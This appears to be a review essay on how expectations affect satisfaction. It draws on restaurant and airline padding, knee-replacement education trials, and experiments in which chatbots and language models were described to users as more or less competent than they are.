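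Students whose partner solved five puzzles were unhappy. Students whose partner solved fifteen were no happier than those whose partner solved ten, even though the extra puzzles earned them money, and they didn't think the partner had worked any harder. A chart in Chicago Booth Review's *Why businesses should work to keep their promises* shows happiness at about −3 for a broken promise, 4 for a kept one and 3 for an exceeded one, on a scale from −5 to 5.

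The researchers found the same pattern with imaginary concert tickets. PsyPost's *Just keep your promises* (2014) reports that people imagined paying for a seat in row 10 and then getting one up to five rows further back or forward. They disliked the worse seats but were no more pleased with the better ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *No Extra Credit for Delivering on Promises* reports that they were slightly less pleased with the better seats than with row 10.

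This seems to contradict the enzyme experiment, where good news felt better as a surprise. Gneezy's answer, according to TIME, is that a promise is a social contract, which people can keep or break but get no extra credit for exceeding. In one of the experiments, people were happier when something beat their expectations than when it met them. The students with the test strips had a forecast rather than a promise. People could take a host's "about twenty minutes" as either one, but a courier's guaranteed delivery date is clearly a promise.

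The puzzle and ticket experiments also differ from padding a quoted wait, which changes the promise but not the wait itself. The experiments kept the promise the same and changed what people received, so no student was promised five puzzles and given ten. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about padding, but they suggest that a provider shouldn't count on gratitude for being early.

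Even with no gratitude at all, a cautious promise can still pay, because it is less likely to turn into a broken one. Suppose that each minute added to a quote costs the provider an amount c, because some customers leave or resent the number. Each minute of lateness costs a larger amount l, and being early is worth nothing. Let F be the share of waits that end within the quoted time. Adding a minute to the quote costs c every time, but it saves l only when the wait would otherwise have overrun, which happens with probability 1 − F. The provider should therefore keep adding minutes as long as

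l(1 − F) > c

and stop when F reaches 1 − c/l. If a minute of lateness costs exactly twice as much as a quoted minute, F is 0.5 and the best quote is the median. If it costs ten times as much, the best quote covers 90% of waits. The hosts who would have quoted 24 minutes, covering 70%, were acting as if lateness cost a little over three times as much.

In this calculation, padding helps only because wait times are uncertain. If every wait lasts exactly 20 minutes, a provider that quotes 20 always keeps its promise, and quoting a longer wait only discourages people. Gneezy and Epley's results thus support leaving a margin for error, but not understating what the provider already knows it can deliver.

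### Airlines and the timetables they write

The US government publishes each large airline's on-time rate, counting a flight as on time if it arrives no more than 15 minutes after its scheduled time. Airlines set their own schedules, so they can improve their rates either by flying more punctually or by scheduling more time for each flight.

Before the government required these reports in 1987, airlines had a reason to keep scheduled flight times short. Fan (2019), in *Schedule creep*, notes that airlines pay crews for at least the scheduled time even when a flight is early, so short schedules saved money. A government study of major hub airports in 1986–87 found that more than half of the major airlines' flights arrived over 15 minutes late.

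*Where did the time go* (Zhang, Salant and Van Mieghem, 2018) covers about 43 million US domestic flights between 1997 and 2017, all on routes that the same airline served throughout. Scheduled durations grew by 8.1%, about twice as much as actual durations. In 1997, Delta's flights from Albuquerque to Atlanta took 170 minutes on average and were scheduled for 167. By 2017, they took 174 minutes and were scheduled for 183.

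To find the cause, the researchers compared each scheduled duration with the average time the airline's flights on that route had taken over the previous two years, and counted any excess as padding. Padding accounted for about half of the growth and time on the ground for a little over 40%, while time in the air had barely changed.

An airline may add padding to stay as punctual as before when its flights become less predictable, or to become more punctual. Zhang and colleagues separated these two reasons by estimating how padding would have grown if only one of them had changed, and found that unpredictability explained very little. They attribute more than 45% of the total growth in scheduled times to airlines deliberately aiming for better punctuality, which they call strategic padding.

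Their model of the airline's decision uses the rule from the previous pages but includes more items in each cost. The cost c includes travelers' time and crew pay, while l includes the business an airline loses after a delay and the expense of rescheduling. The model predicts scheduled durations very accurately, but mostly because past flight times predict them, so the close fit isn't evidence about motives.

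Airlines may also pad schedules to limit the spread of delays rather than to improve their punctuality scores. AirInsight, an aviation analysis site, describes padding as a shock absorber, since one delayed morning flight can make dozens of later ones late. In Zhang and colleagues' figures, padding added only to protect connections would still count as strategic.

Forbes, Lederman and Wither (2019), in *Quality disclosure when firms set their own quality targets*, examined how schedules changed when three airlines newly had to report their punctuality. The three lengthened their schedules by 1.4 minutes on average. Airlines that were already reporting added about 2.3 minutes on routes where they competed with the three. Actual flight times didn't change, but the longer schedules improved these rivals' on-time performance by 15%.

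Fan found the same upward drift outside the United States, in a sample of 100 busy routes around the world between 1986 and 2016. Scheduled times rose by about 19 minutes per flight. Traffic growth, congestion, aircraft type, fuel prices and other influences explained all but 6.2 to 9.8 minutes of that rise, depending on the statistical method. The unexplained part is an upper guess at deliberate padding, because it also includes anything the statistics missed. European rules give airlines another incentive to pad schedules, since the compensation they owe for a delay depends on the scheduled arrival time.

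These airline studies measured timetables and did not measure how passengers felt. Fan cites earlier research that linked better on-time figures to fewer complaints, but passengers may complain less because flights really are more reliable. Padding also may not be the best way to improve the figures. The UB School of Management's *How to make flights more punctual* summarizes a study of 11 years of US flights, which found that airlines gained most by changing how they operate.

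### When underpromising stops paying

The most obvious risk is that customers leave. In the emergency department, most patients had little choice but to wait, which may be one reason padding worked there. Shepperd and colleagues point out that a clothing store can lose its customers to competitors by advertising poor service, but runs little risk if it is the only one in town. A few of their hosts said they would quote less than the average wait for this reason.

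Competition also appears to make airlines pad their schedules less, perhaps because travelers who can choose between two flights may prefer the one that looks shorter. Zhang and colleagues found that two years after a rival joined a route, the other airlines' target for on-time arrivals, as inferred from their timetables, was about 4.5 percentage points lower. When an airline left, the target was about 3.9 points higher. These results can't prove that competition caused the changes, because airlines don't join and leave routes at random.

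But competition can also spread padding, as it did among the rivals of the newly reporting airlines. The effect of competition probably depends on what customers compare. A longer scheduled time puts a flight lower on a booking page sorted by duration, but helps the airline in a published punctuality ranking.

Quotes that are too short also lose customers, but later than quotes that are too long. *Linking Delay Announcements, Abandonment, and Service Time*, a study of call center data, found that each extra minute past the quoted wait raised the rate at which callers hung up by as much as 52%. Customers put off by a long quote leave at the start and rarely give a rating, so a restaurant that scares off its least patient diners may see its average rating rise while its business shrinks.

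Regular customers can also learn to discount the quoted time. Debo, a researcher on the emergency department experiment, told the Tuck School of Business that if a hospital always adds 30 minutes, patients will eventually subtract them. Similarly, PsyPost quotes Gneezy on her "lack of appreciation" for Amazon's early deliveries.

Once customers learn to discount padded waiting times, accurate ones disappoint them. If every restaurant in town says 24 minutes when it means 20, and diners have learned to correct for this, they will take an honest host's quote of 20 minutes to mean about 17. When the table is ready at 20 minutes, the host will seem to have broken a promise. At that point the padding no longer pleases anyone, but a restaurant that drops it alone risks disappointing its customers.

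Shepperd and colleagues saw the same limit in politics. Before the 2000 presidential debates, Republicans publicly lamented George W. Bush's speaking skills, and his capable performance then won great praise. The tactic worked less well in 2004, after voters had listened to him for four years.

A promise can also be too low to believe or too unpleasant to hear. The overestimates in the waiting studies were modest, about 13% to 20%, and Shepperd and colleagues suspect that staff avoid larger ones for fear of seeming manipulative or driving people away. In the emergency department, quoting the 90th-percentile wait worked less well than quoting the 70th. The researchers' explanation is that patients found the longer quote discouraging, but some may also have doubted it.

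Finally, a low expectation can change the result itself, though it doesn't affect how soon a restaurant table frees up. Shepperd and colleagues warn that a patient who hears an exaggerated recovery time may be pleased to beat it, yet recover more slowly than a patient with a demanding but reachable goal. They suggest that lowering expectations does the least harm when people can't affect the outcome, and that high expectations may be wiser when they can.

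## Knee replacement patients told to expect less

Recovery from knee replacement takes months of exercise. Researchers have randomly chosen some patients to receive a more sober forecast than others, then asked all of them a year later how satisfied they were.

### One unsatisfied patient in five

A knee replacement usually relieves much of the pain of arthritis, and more than 95% of the implants last at least 15 years. Yet *The EKSPECT study* (Tolk, Janssen and colleagues, 2018) put satisfaction at only about 80%, which leaves one patient in five unsatisfied to some extent. That share may be too high, since a later review of 21 articles, *Are 20% of Patients Actually Dissatisfied Following Total Knee Arthroplasty?* (2023), found that an average of 10% were dissatisfied. The review listed unmet expectations among the main causes, along with complications, lasting pain and stiffness.

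*The Role of Patient Expectations in Treatment Outcome and Satisfaction in Osteoarthritis* (Flores-Cortés, Stanton and Cuenca-Martínez, 2025) cites a study in which 85% of patients expected to be free of pain, but only 43% were. In the same study, 52% expected no limits on their usual activities, but only 20% had none. HSS, a New York orthopedic hospital, found that patients most often based their expectations on other people's successful operations, which may explain some of this optimism.

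Tolk and colleagues report that patients with unmet expectations are up to ten times as likely to be dissatisfied. This doesn't make a strong case for lowering expectations, because someone whose knee still hurts will tend to report both an unmet expectation and dissatisfaction, whatever they predicted beforehand. Expectations recorded before surgery predict satisfaction much less well. In *High Expectations Among Patients Who Have Undergone TKA*, Vogel, Kaelin and colleagues (2024) followed 193 patients and found a correlation of −.13 between expectations and satisfaction a year later, too weak to distinguish from zero.

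Even a clear correlation between expectations and satisfaction would be hard to interpret. Braceworks' *Expectations may influence post-knee replacement experiences* (2023) relays a commenter's suggestion that patients who expect to be dissatisfied may have foreseen a poor result. In that case, changing their expectations might not help them.

### The EKSPECT trial

In a study published in 2021, Tolk and colleagues randomly assigned 204 patients awaiting a first knee replacement at a Dutch teaching hospital to two groups. Both groups could attend the usual class on the operation and the weeks after it. One group was offered an extra half hour on what life would be like a year after surgery.

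The lecturer told patients that most people have much less pain and manage daily life better, but that some pain often remains. About 80% of patients can't kneel or squat without symptoms. Nearly all can do gentle sports, but only 43% return to high-impact ones. The lecture also covered how age, weight and other illnesses affect the outcome. Patients knew that the researchers were comparing two classes, but not how the classes differed.

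The researchers measured expectations with a questionnaire on 19 items, such as pain, stairs and kneeling, and converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 100. A year after surgery they asked how much improvement patients had actually had, on the same scale. Tolk (2020), in *Expectations and Outcome in Knee and Hip Arthroplasty*, gives these averages:

| Group | Expected, before the class | Expected, just before surgery | Reported a year later |
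|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | 69.1 | 62.8 | 62.9 |
| Usual class only | 72.4 | 72.8 | 61.9 |

Tolk puts the fall in the extra-class group at 6.9 points, slightly more than the table implies, probably because some patients answered only once. The two groups ended up with nearly the same result. On average, patients offered the extra class had predicted it almost exactly, while the others had been about 11 points too hopeful. So the trial tested correcting inflated expectations, not underpromising.

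Expectations matched results less closely on single items, which patients scored from 0 to 4. The extra-class group was still a little too hopeful about kneeling, expecting 1.9 and reporting 1.6. They expected 2.4 for driving and public transport and reported 2.8, so the class may have made them slightly too pessimistic about those.

A year after surgery, 65 of 93 patients in the extra-class group (69.9%) were very satisfied, which meant scoring their satisfaction 8 or more out of 10. In the other group, 55 of 94 (58.5%) were very satisfied. The difference is 11.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.4 to 25.2, so the data are compatible with a large benefit or none. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a gain of 20 points, so it was too small to detect one of 11 reliably. The median score was 8 in both groups.

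The extra-class group also had more of its expectations fulfilled, 70% against 58.6%, a statistically significant difference. But such a difference is almost automatic when one group expects less and both get the same result. For kneeling, 73% of the extra-class group got at least what they expected, against 38% of the others, although both groups kneeled about equally badly.

### The patients who attended

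Tolk also compared only the patients who had gone to their classes. In the extra-class group, 74.4% of them were very satisfied, against 56.9% in the other group. The difference was 17.4 percentage points, with an interval from 3.3 to 31.6, which excludes zero.

One of the numbers behind this result is wrong. Both the abstract and the full paper give the first figure as 61 of 86 patients, but that is 70.9%. A count of 64 would give 74.4% and also fits the reported gap and interval, so "61" is probably a misprint. If 61 were correct, the gap would shrink to 14 points and its interval would just include zero.

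Even with the right count, this is weaker evidence than the comparison of everyone. Random assignment makes two groups alike at the start, apart from chance differences, but people who skip a class may be more ill or less committed to their recovery than those who turn up. Removing them can leave two groups that weren't comparable to begin with.

Tolk argues, correctly, that a class can only affect people who attend it, and this justifies a small correction. If the seven absentees among the 93 patients in the extra-class group got no benefit, the group's 11.4-point gain implies a gain of about 12 points among the 86 who attended, not 17.

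The rest comes from which patients were removed. If 64 is the right count, only one of the seven absentees in the extra-class group was very satisfied, compared with six of the eight in the other group. The extra class can't have caused that difference, because those seven patients didn't attend it. But the researchers had planned this analysis in advance and removed similar numbers from each group, which counts in the analysis's favor.

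In both comparisons, part of any gain could come from the extra half hour of attention rather than from the forecast, because the control group had no session of the same length on another subject.

### A Korean trial and a Canadian one

Nam, Yoo and colleagues (2023) found a larger effect in *Preoperative education on realistic expectations improves the satisfaction of patients*. They randomly assigned 172 patients to standard education, either alone or with a module on realistic expectations. More than a year after surgery, 65 of 78 patients assigned the module were satisfied (83.3%), compared with 52 of 80 assigned standard education alone (65.0%).

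The benefit seemed greatest in patients with signs of central sensitization, a condition in which the nervous system amplifies pain. Among those with the highest scores for it, 15 of the 16 who had the module were satisfied, compared with 12 of the 19 who didn't. These numbers are small, and the module seems to have helped other patients too. Among the rest, about 81% of those who had the module were satisfied, compared with 66% of those who didn't.

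But patients who had the module also reported less pain and stiffness and better physical and mental health at six months, and Nam and colleagues conclude that the effect on pain lasted beyond a year. So we can't assume that the whole gain came from patients comparing their results with lower expectations. The module may have calmed patients who would otherwise have taken every ache as a sign of failure, or encouraged them to keep exercising. Patients who expected some pain may also have rated the same ache as milder, since a pain score is partly a judgment. The trial can't separate these explanations.

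In the Dutch trial, pain, physical function and general health were similar in both groups after a year. If the gain in satisfaction there was real, it more likely came from patients judging similar results against lower expectations. Neither trial showed the assimilation effect that might have worried the surgeons, in which patients who expect more pain feel more of it.

A larger Canadian trial, *Effect of an e-Learning Tool on Expectations and Satisfaction* (2018), found no benefit from an online education tool. It compared 209 patients assigned the tool with 207 who got only the standard education. A year later, 78.6% of the tool group and 78.2% of the other group were satisfied, and about 21% to 22% of each group had unmet expectations. The confidence interval for the difference in satisfaction ran from roughly 8 points worse to 10 points better, so this tool is unlikely to produce a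 gain as large as the Korean one.

The tool may have failed to change what patients expected. The researchers couldn't check, because they took their preoperative measurements before patients used it. In a trial of 320 hip and knee patients summarized by OrthoEvidence (2013), a class on the first year of recovery did lower expectations, to about the surgeons' level. People may also take a forecast more seriously from a doctor in person than from a website.

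The trials make it plausible that correcting patients' expectations raises satisfaction somewhat, but the size of the effect is very uncertain and may depend on how patients are given the information.

### Correcting a forecast and understating it

The Dutch class has an ethical case whatever its effect on ratings, because a patient who knows that kneeling will probably remain difficult can weigh that against the likely relief from pain. A carpet layer may reasonably decide differently from an accountant.

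The class came rather late for such a decision, though. The patients had already agreed to surgery and had a date for it, and they typically attended about two weeks before the operation. They could still prepare for the result, for example by arranging different work. But if the aim is to help people choose, the surgeon should give them the same facts at the consultation where they decide.

It also isn't clear whose forecast should be treated as correct. Tolk reports that surgeons generally expect less than their patients do, whereas Jones and Suarez-Almazor (2017), in *Patient Expectations and Total Knee Arthroplasty*, say surgeons tend to be more optimistic. A surgeon's opinion is therefore a poor standard for what patients should expect. Figures on how earlier patients fared are better, but they describe a group, and an individual patient's result may differ.

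Predicting one patient's result is much harder. Tolk and others built models from Dutch registry data on 7,071 patients. For kneeling, squatting, pain and satisfaction, the models scored between 0.58 and 0.64 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An accurate group average will therefore be too low for some patients, and Tolk thinks some probably need their expectations raised.

If a surgeon knows the figures and deliberately predicts a worse outcome, some patients will refuse an operation they would have wanted had they known the truth. Jones and Suarez-Almazor report that about 30% of potential candidates are already unwilling to have the surgery, and that expectations influence the choice.

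These refusals can improve the surgeon's ratings. Suppose 80 of 100 candidates would be satisfied with a new knee. After a gloomy forecast, 30 candidates decline surgery, including 18 of the 80. Of the 70 who go ahead, 62 are satisfied, so the satisfaction rate rises from 80% to 89%, but 18 people have missed an operation they would have been glad to have.

Patients who expect less but still have the surgery may put less effort into their recovery. Tolk and colleagues warn that very low expectations can weaken motivation and may also have a nocebo effect, in which expecting a bad result makes symptoms worse. In the studies that Flores-Cortés and colleagues reviewed, people who expected more from exercise stuck to it better, while those who expected little from treatment had less contact with clinicians. This evidence is mostly correlational, and optimistic people may differ in other ways,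 but it is still a good reason not to try making patients falsely pessimistic.

The simple model of satisfaction from the first section shows why ratings might not reveal the damage. In the table there, with assimilation at 0.2, lowering the expectation from 6 to 5 raised satisfaction from 3.0 to 3.3, but the true quality stayed at 6. If the patient exercises less and the knee ends up at 5.8, satisfaction is still 3.14. In general, if each point taken off the expectation lowers the true result by m points, satisfaction changes by

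0.3 − 0.8m

which is positive as long as m is below 0.375. Within that range the patient has a worse knee and gives a better rating.

A surgeon can be cautious without any of this, but as with waiting times, the wording matters. The surgeon can truthfully say that most patients still have trouble kneeling, which leaves room for a pleasant surprise, but can't know that a particular patient will never kneel again. Tolk and colleagues borrow the phrase "optimistic realism" for the balance they want, in which hopes are high enough to motivate patients but not so high that disappointment is likely.

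### A real benefit or a changed report

Suppose the Dutch class really did make more patients very satisfied. Their knees were no better, so it's fair to ask what they gained.

One answer is that they were spared a disappointment. Someone who was counting on playing tennis again may spend months wondering whether the operation failed or whether they did their exercises wrong, while a patient with the same knee who knew the odds has fewer of those worries. Knowing the odds can also protect things that matter more than mood. Lützner, Beyer and colleagues (2023), in *Fulfilment of patients’ mandatory expectations are crucial for satisfaction*, had 352 patients mark each of 31 expectations as mandatory, desirable or unimportant, and found that satisfaction depended heavily on whether the mandatory ones were fulfilled. If someone's job requires kneeling, an accurate forecast lets them plan for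 another job or decline the surgery.

A skeptic would say the class changed only how patients used the scale, as with the diner who calls a roadside burger excellent. The Dutch researchers asked patients how satisfied they were with the result of the operation, and the results themselves, as patients reported them, were the same in both groups. The two groups also rated their general health almost identically, at medians of 79 and 80 out of 100, which gives no sign that disappointment was affecting the control group's lives. But general health is a crude measure of this, because a healthy person can still regret an operation.

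Disappointment may also fade on its own. A review cited by Flores-Cortés and colleagues suggests that patients revise their expectations after surgery to be closer to the result they got. If so, a corrected forecast might help patients mostly in the first few months, and a questionnaire after a year would miss much of that benefit. To help find out, researchers could ask patients during those months about regret, low mood and whether they would choose the operation again.

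Surgeons owe patients accurate information even if correcting their expectations does nothing for satisfaction ratings. But higher satisfaction is the only benefit that could justify deliberately understating the results of surgery, and it would have to outweigh refused operations and weaker recoveries. The effect on satisfaction also matters to anyone who uses ratings to compare hospitals. If the Dutch estimate is right, the share of very satisfied patients would be 11 percentage points higher at a hospital that offers the class than at one that doesn't, with no difference in how well their knees work.

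## One chatbot described as more or less competent

Chatbots are convenient for testing the effect of expectations because researchers can describe the same chatbot differently to different people. Two early experiments, from 2019 and 2020, predate today's assistants. In one, a person secretly played the chatbot. The other used a simple program that looked for meeting requests in emails.

### A travel assistant with a person behind it

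In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020), participants planned a trip by text chat. They compared New York, Berlin and Paris, then chose a hotel and round-trip flights from Montreal. They thought they were chatting with a bot, but five customer-support workers typed the replies, a method called a Wizard of Oz study. The workers looked up flights and hotels in a database, kept their tone neutral and told participants when they didn't have an answer. The workers didn't know how the researchers had described the bot to participants.

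The description was one sentence, which told participants what kind of person the bot was modeled after. The researchers wanted to vary competence and warmth, which many psychologists consider the two main dimensions on which people judge each other. They used four descriptions:

- a "trained professional travel assistant" (competent and warm)
- a "shrewd travel executive" (competent and cold)
- a "toddler" (incompetent and warm)
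- an "inexperienced teenager" (incompetent and cold)

A fifth group got no description. The study had 140 participants after the researchers excluded 13 for suspecting that the bot was human.

Participants predicted the bot's usability and warmth before the chat and rated both again afterwards. The usability questions included whether the bot was frustrating and whether it met their requirements. After the chat, participants also rated how likely they were to keep using the bot (intention to adopt) and to cooperate with it and help it (desire to cooperate). The last column of the table shows how much of the variation in answers the bot's described competence explains.

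| Rating (1 to 5) | Low competence | High competence | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability, predicted | 2.41 | 3.10 | 12% |
| Usability, after the chat | 4.02 | 3.58 | 6% |
| Intention to adopt | 4.25 | 3.42 | 12% |
| Desire to cooperate | 4.39 | 3.69 | 19% |

People who expected less were happier on all three measures. This contrast effect was large for a one-sentence description of the chatbot. By comparison, expectation explained at most 5% of the variation in satisfaction in Ross and Kraft's product tests.

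Khadpe and colleagues conclude that people forgive gaps in a bot's knowledge when they expected little of it, but are harsher on a bot they expected to be competent. Their usability ratings only partly support this. Even the high-competence groups found the bot more usable than they had predicted, with an average rating of 3.58 against a prediction of 3.10. The study therefore compares bots that exceeded expectations by a lot with bots that exceeded them by a little, and doesn't show what happens when a chatbot falls short of its description.

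The usability ratings also don't fit the simple model from the first section, in which lowering expectations can't make a product seem better. One explanation is that questions about frustration and unmet requirements partly measure satisfaction, so the contrast affects those answers too.

Asking for predictions may have enlarged the effect. If the questionnaire prompted people to look for faults, as Simonson and Ofir's work suggests, it would have made the high-competence groups more critical but not those who expected little.

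### Why warmth worked the other way

People were more willing to cooperate with a bot described as warm (4.23) than with one described as cold (3.85). They also wrote more to it (101 words versus 82) and chatted for about four minutes longer. But describing the bot as warm had no reliable effect on usability or on intention to adopt it.

Khadpe and colleagues attribute the effect on cooperation to assimilation, meaning that people who expected a warm bot interpreted the same neutral replies as warmer. The warmth ratings give little support to this explanation. Before the chat, the warm and cold descriptions produced ratings 0.82 points apart. People who expected a cold bot mostly changed their minds, and after the chat the gap was only 0.14 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

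It seems more likely that the description changed how people behaved. Someone who expects a good-natured bot may ask it more questions and so get more help. People may also prefer to cooperate with a bot they have heard is nice, regardless of how it behaves.

Later findings about warm chatbots are mixed. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites one study in which warmth didn't make people more accepting of chatbots, and another in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its advice was worse.

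### Finer steps of competence

The second study used the same travel task with 120 new participants. Five groups of 20 heard that the bot was modeled after a toddler, a middle schooler, a young student, a recent graduate or a trained professional, and a sixth group received no description of the bot.

Intention to adopt was 4.42 for the toddler, 3.55 for the young student, 3.45 for the recent graduate and 3.35 for the professional. The toddler scored significantly higher than the other three, but the differences among those three could easily be due to chance. Desire to cooperate was also highest for the toddler (4.50) but lowest for the young student (3.52), with the graduate (3.95) and the professional (3.87) in between.

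The group that heard no description chose the best-fitting one after the chat, and their average choice was close to the recent graduate. If that description is accurate, calling the bot a young student undersold it slightly and raised intention to adopt by only 0.1. The study therefore supports extreme underselling much better than the slight underselling a cautious company might try.

The toddler description may also be a special case. Toddlers can't book flights, so some participants may have taken it as a joke. And one of the cooperation questions asked how likely people would be to help the AI, and it is natural to help a toddler. But the first study found no sign that the benefit of low competence depended on warmth, which suggests that the chatbot described as an inexperienced teenager benefited too.

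Anderson's harsh descriptions of a pen lowered its ratings, perhaps because people learned from them which faults to look for. The word "toddler" doesn't suggest any particular fault.

### Attracting users and pleasing them

In the first two studies, the researchers had already recruited people to use the bot. For the third, Khadpe and colleagues showed 80 new people one of the four original descriptions and asked how likely they were to try such a system and go on using it. The competent descriptions averaged 2.95 out of 5 and the incompetent ones 1.50. The trained professional scored highest, at 3.35, while the toddler scored 1.63 and the teenager 1.38. The reported statistics don't quite fit a sample of 80, but the difference between the competent and incompetent descriptions is too large for that to matter much.

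So the descriptions that led to the most satisfaction after use attracted the fewest people beforehand. As a crude illustration, suppose 1,000 people see each kind of description, and treat each rating as a probability, with 1 as 0% and 5 as 100%.

| Description | Try it | Keep using it | Share of triers who stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High competence | 488 | 295 | 60% |
| Low competence | 125 | 102 | 81% |

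A larger share of the people who try the undersold bot stay, but it ends up with about a third as many users. Underselling gains users only if it raises the share who stay by a larger factor than it cuts the share who try. Here it multiplies the share who stay by 1.3 but divides the share who try by 3.9. Real users also choose which bots to try, and those willing to try a bot described as a toddler might be easier to please than the people the researchers assigned to it.

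A company that judges its chatbot by average rating would choose the toddler, and one that counts users would choose the professional.

Marketing researchers had already analyzed this conflict. *Setting Quality Expectations When Entering a Market* (Kopalle and Lehmann, 2006) models a company that sells a new product in two periods. In the first, people's expectations depend partly on the advertised quality and partly on the true quality, and higher expectations bring more buyers. Buyers then compare the product with what they expected, and more satisfied buyers are more likely to buy again in the second period.

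Kopalle and Lehmann estimated how people react to good and bad surprises from a study of 200 shoppers who imagined buying car tires. They counted second-period sales three times to represent all later purchases. In their main example, the most profitable choice was to make tires that last 37,500 miles and advertise them as lasting 45,000, an exaggeration of 20%. The table shows the effect of other claims about the same tires.

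| Advertised life (miles) | Chance of buying, first period | Chance of buying, second period | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 25.3% | 41.5% | 7.60 |
| 40,000 | 27.3% | 42.3% | 7.85 |
| 60,000 | 29.4% | 41.1% | 7.76 |

Severe understatement loses sales in both periods, because it leaves fewer satisfied buyers to come back. But profit varies by only about 3% across the table, so the company has little to gain from getting the claim exactly right.

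In the model, understating quality can be profitable when buyers react strongly to surprises, believe the advertising, and will provide most of their revenue later. These conditions could fit a famous AI company that sells monthly subscriptions better than an unknown start-up. However, the model assumes that buyers perceive quality accurately. If assimilation made a product seem better when its advertised quality was higher, understatement would be profitable less often.

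A company could also try to get both benefits by attracting people with a high-competence description and lowering their expectations once they arrive. Khadpe and colleagues suggest that the bot could open by mentioning that it is still learning, or introduce itself as a trainee who will grow into a professional, but they didn't test either idea. An opening remark reaches only people who have already decided to try the product, so it avoids most of the loss of potential users that the third study found. The remark is honest if the bot is unreliable. If not, the company is understating the bot's competence to please users after overstating it to attract them.

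### A scheduling assistant that was wrong half the time

*Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) tested more honest ways to lower expectations. Its Scheduling Assistant highlighted sentences in emails that seemed to ask for a meeting, and users could click a highlight to add the meeting to their calendar. In early tests, people expected the assistant to be correct about 75% of the time. The researchers set its accuracy at 50% so that it would disappoint most people.

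They tried three ways of preparing users:

- An accuracy indicator, which was a half-filled gauge with the figure 50%.
- An explanation with four example sentences, from an obvious meeting request to an unlikely one, and the program's verdict on each. One verdict was arguably a mistake.
- A slider for choosing between fewer highlights, with more missed requests, and more highlights, with more false alarms. The researchers had fixed each person's set of errors in advance, so the slider apparently changed only how much control people felt they had.

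In a first study, with 116 people after exclusions, those who saw the gauge expected about 68% accuracy, while the others expected about 79%. The gauge lowered expectations, but they were still well above the 50% it showed.

In the second study, 325 people used the assistant to handle 20 emails. It had two versions, and each was right about ten of the emails. One version made eight wrong highlights and missed two requests, while the other made two wrong highlights and missed eight requests. The researchers expected people to prefer the version that missed more requests, since designers commonly assume that visible mistakes annoy users most.

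People preferred the version that gave false alarms to the one that missed requests. They rated their acceptance of it at 5.65 out of 7, against 5.12 for the other, and estimated its accuracy at about 71%, against 58%. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest this is because users can ignore a wrong highlight at a glance, but when a request is missed they have to read the email closely and enter the meeting by hand.

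The two versions were equally accurate, but the comparison was not fully even. Each version found five real requests, out of seven in the false-alarm group's inbox and 13 in the other group's, so the other group had more scheduling to do, and more of it by hand. Participants also rated accuracy on a scale from never to always correctly detecting meetings. The false-alarm version detected 71% of them, so its users may have answered correctly rather than overestimated the assistant.

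Preparing users helped only with the version that missed requests. Acceptance of that version was 4.56 among people with no preparation and 5.23 among those who saw one of the three designs. Satisfaction was 3.86 and 4.43 in the same two groups. Preparation made no significant difference with the false-alarm version, which people already liked. This suggests that lowering expectations raises ratings only for a product that would otherwise disappoint.

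That conclusion rests on a small comparison, because only 23 people used the disappointing version without preparation. There was also no significant effect when the two versions were combined. The slider had the clearest effect on acceptance, so part of the gain may have come from users feeling in control rather than from lower expectations.

Experiments on customer service chatbots had similar results. The American Marketing Association's *When Humanlike Chatbots Miss the Mark in Customer Service Interactions* (2021) reports that people thought worse of a company when a humanlike chatbot failed to solve their problem than when a less humanlike one failed. When the chatbot solved the problem, how humanlike it was made no difference. Lowering expectations before the chat softened angry customers' reactions to the humanlike chatbot. Khadpe's travel bot is the exception, since low expectations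 raised its ratings even though it did its job well.

### How far these results carry over

The human operators were good at their job, so users who read a low-competence description were nearly always pleasantly surprised. A real assistant sometimes fails, and a user told that it is like a toddler may take the failure as confirmation of that description. Khadpe and colleagues recommend testing their descriptions on less competent agents.

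Travel planning is also easy to check, because anyone can see whether a flight leaves on the right day. This may have favored contrast, as with Habel and colleagues' careful viewers. Contrast could be weaker when people ask an assistant for legal or medical advice.

The scheduling assistant had one job, so a single number could describe its accuracy. A general assistant may be excellent at one request and poor at the next, and no gauge could set accurate expectations for both. Kocielnik and colleagues also caution that their assistant was a casual tool whose mistakes had minor consequences, unlike those of a medical system.

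It may also be hard to persuade people that an AI system is incompetent. In *AI enhances our performance*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) told some participants that an AI system would make them worse at a letter-recognition task and more stressed, and told others that it would help. No AI was actually involved. Both groups expected to do better with the system, and a follow-up with 95 people online again found that the negative description didn't lower expectations. If a plain warning doesn't lower expectations, a word like "toddler" might not either, although Khadpe's descriptions clearly did change what people predicted.

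Public attitudes have also changed since these experiments. *From tools to thieves* (2025) found that people had rapidly come to see AI as warmer and more humanlike. Many users can now compare what a company tells them with their own experience of assistants.

Some of the evidence favors assimilation. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), people who believed an AI system was adapting a task to them thought they performed better, although the system did nothing. In *Trapped by Expectations* (2025), a study of people searching for information with a language model, satisfaction correlated at only .17 with the share of prompts whose answers beat expectations.

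Khadpe and colleagues' retrospective look at five real chatbots is inconclusive. The public descriptions of all five suggested fairly high competence, yet Xiaoice, Replika and Woebot attracted loyal users, while Microsoft withdrew Tay within 16 hours. They note that Tay's description was much colder. That may have mattered, but the success of the other three doesn't support underselling a chatbot.

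Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested real GPT and Claude models in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*. They found that an oversold model's advantage shrank but did not disappear once people used it, perhaps because the tasks were harder to judge than a flight booking and the descriptions were less extreme than "toddler".

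## One language model presented as better or worse than it is

Morabito and colleagues gave each of 162 people one of six language models and misdescribed it to two thirds of them. Participants read the kind of product page a company might publish and then used a real model, so the study is closer to how people encounter AI assistants today than the travel bot study is. It also shows why we need to distinguish how much someone's opinion of a model improves from how high that opinion ends up.

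### Three tasks and a product page

The researchers chose three models from each family and ranked them by public benchmark results. The GPT models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the Claude models were Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4. Before starting, each participant saw a page with a model's name, release year and scores from 1 to 4 for reasoning, speed and creativity, next to the scores of the other models in its family.

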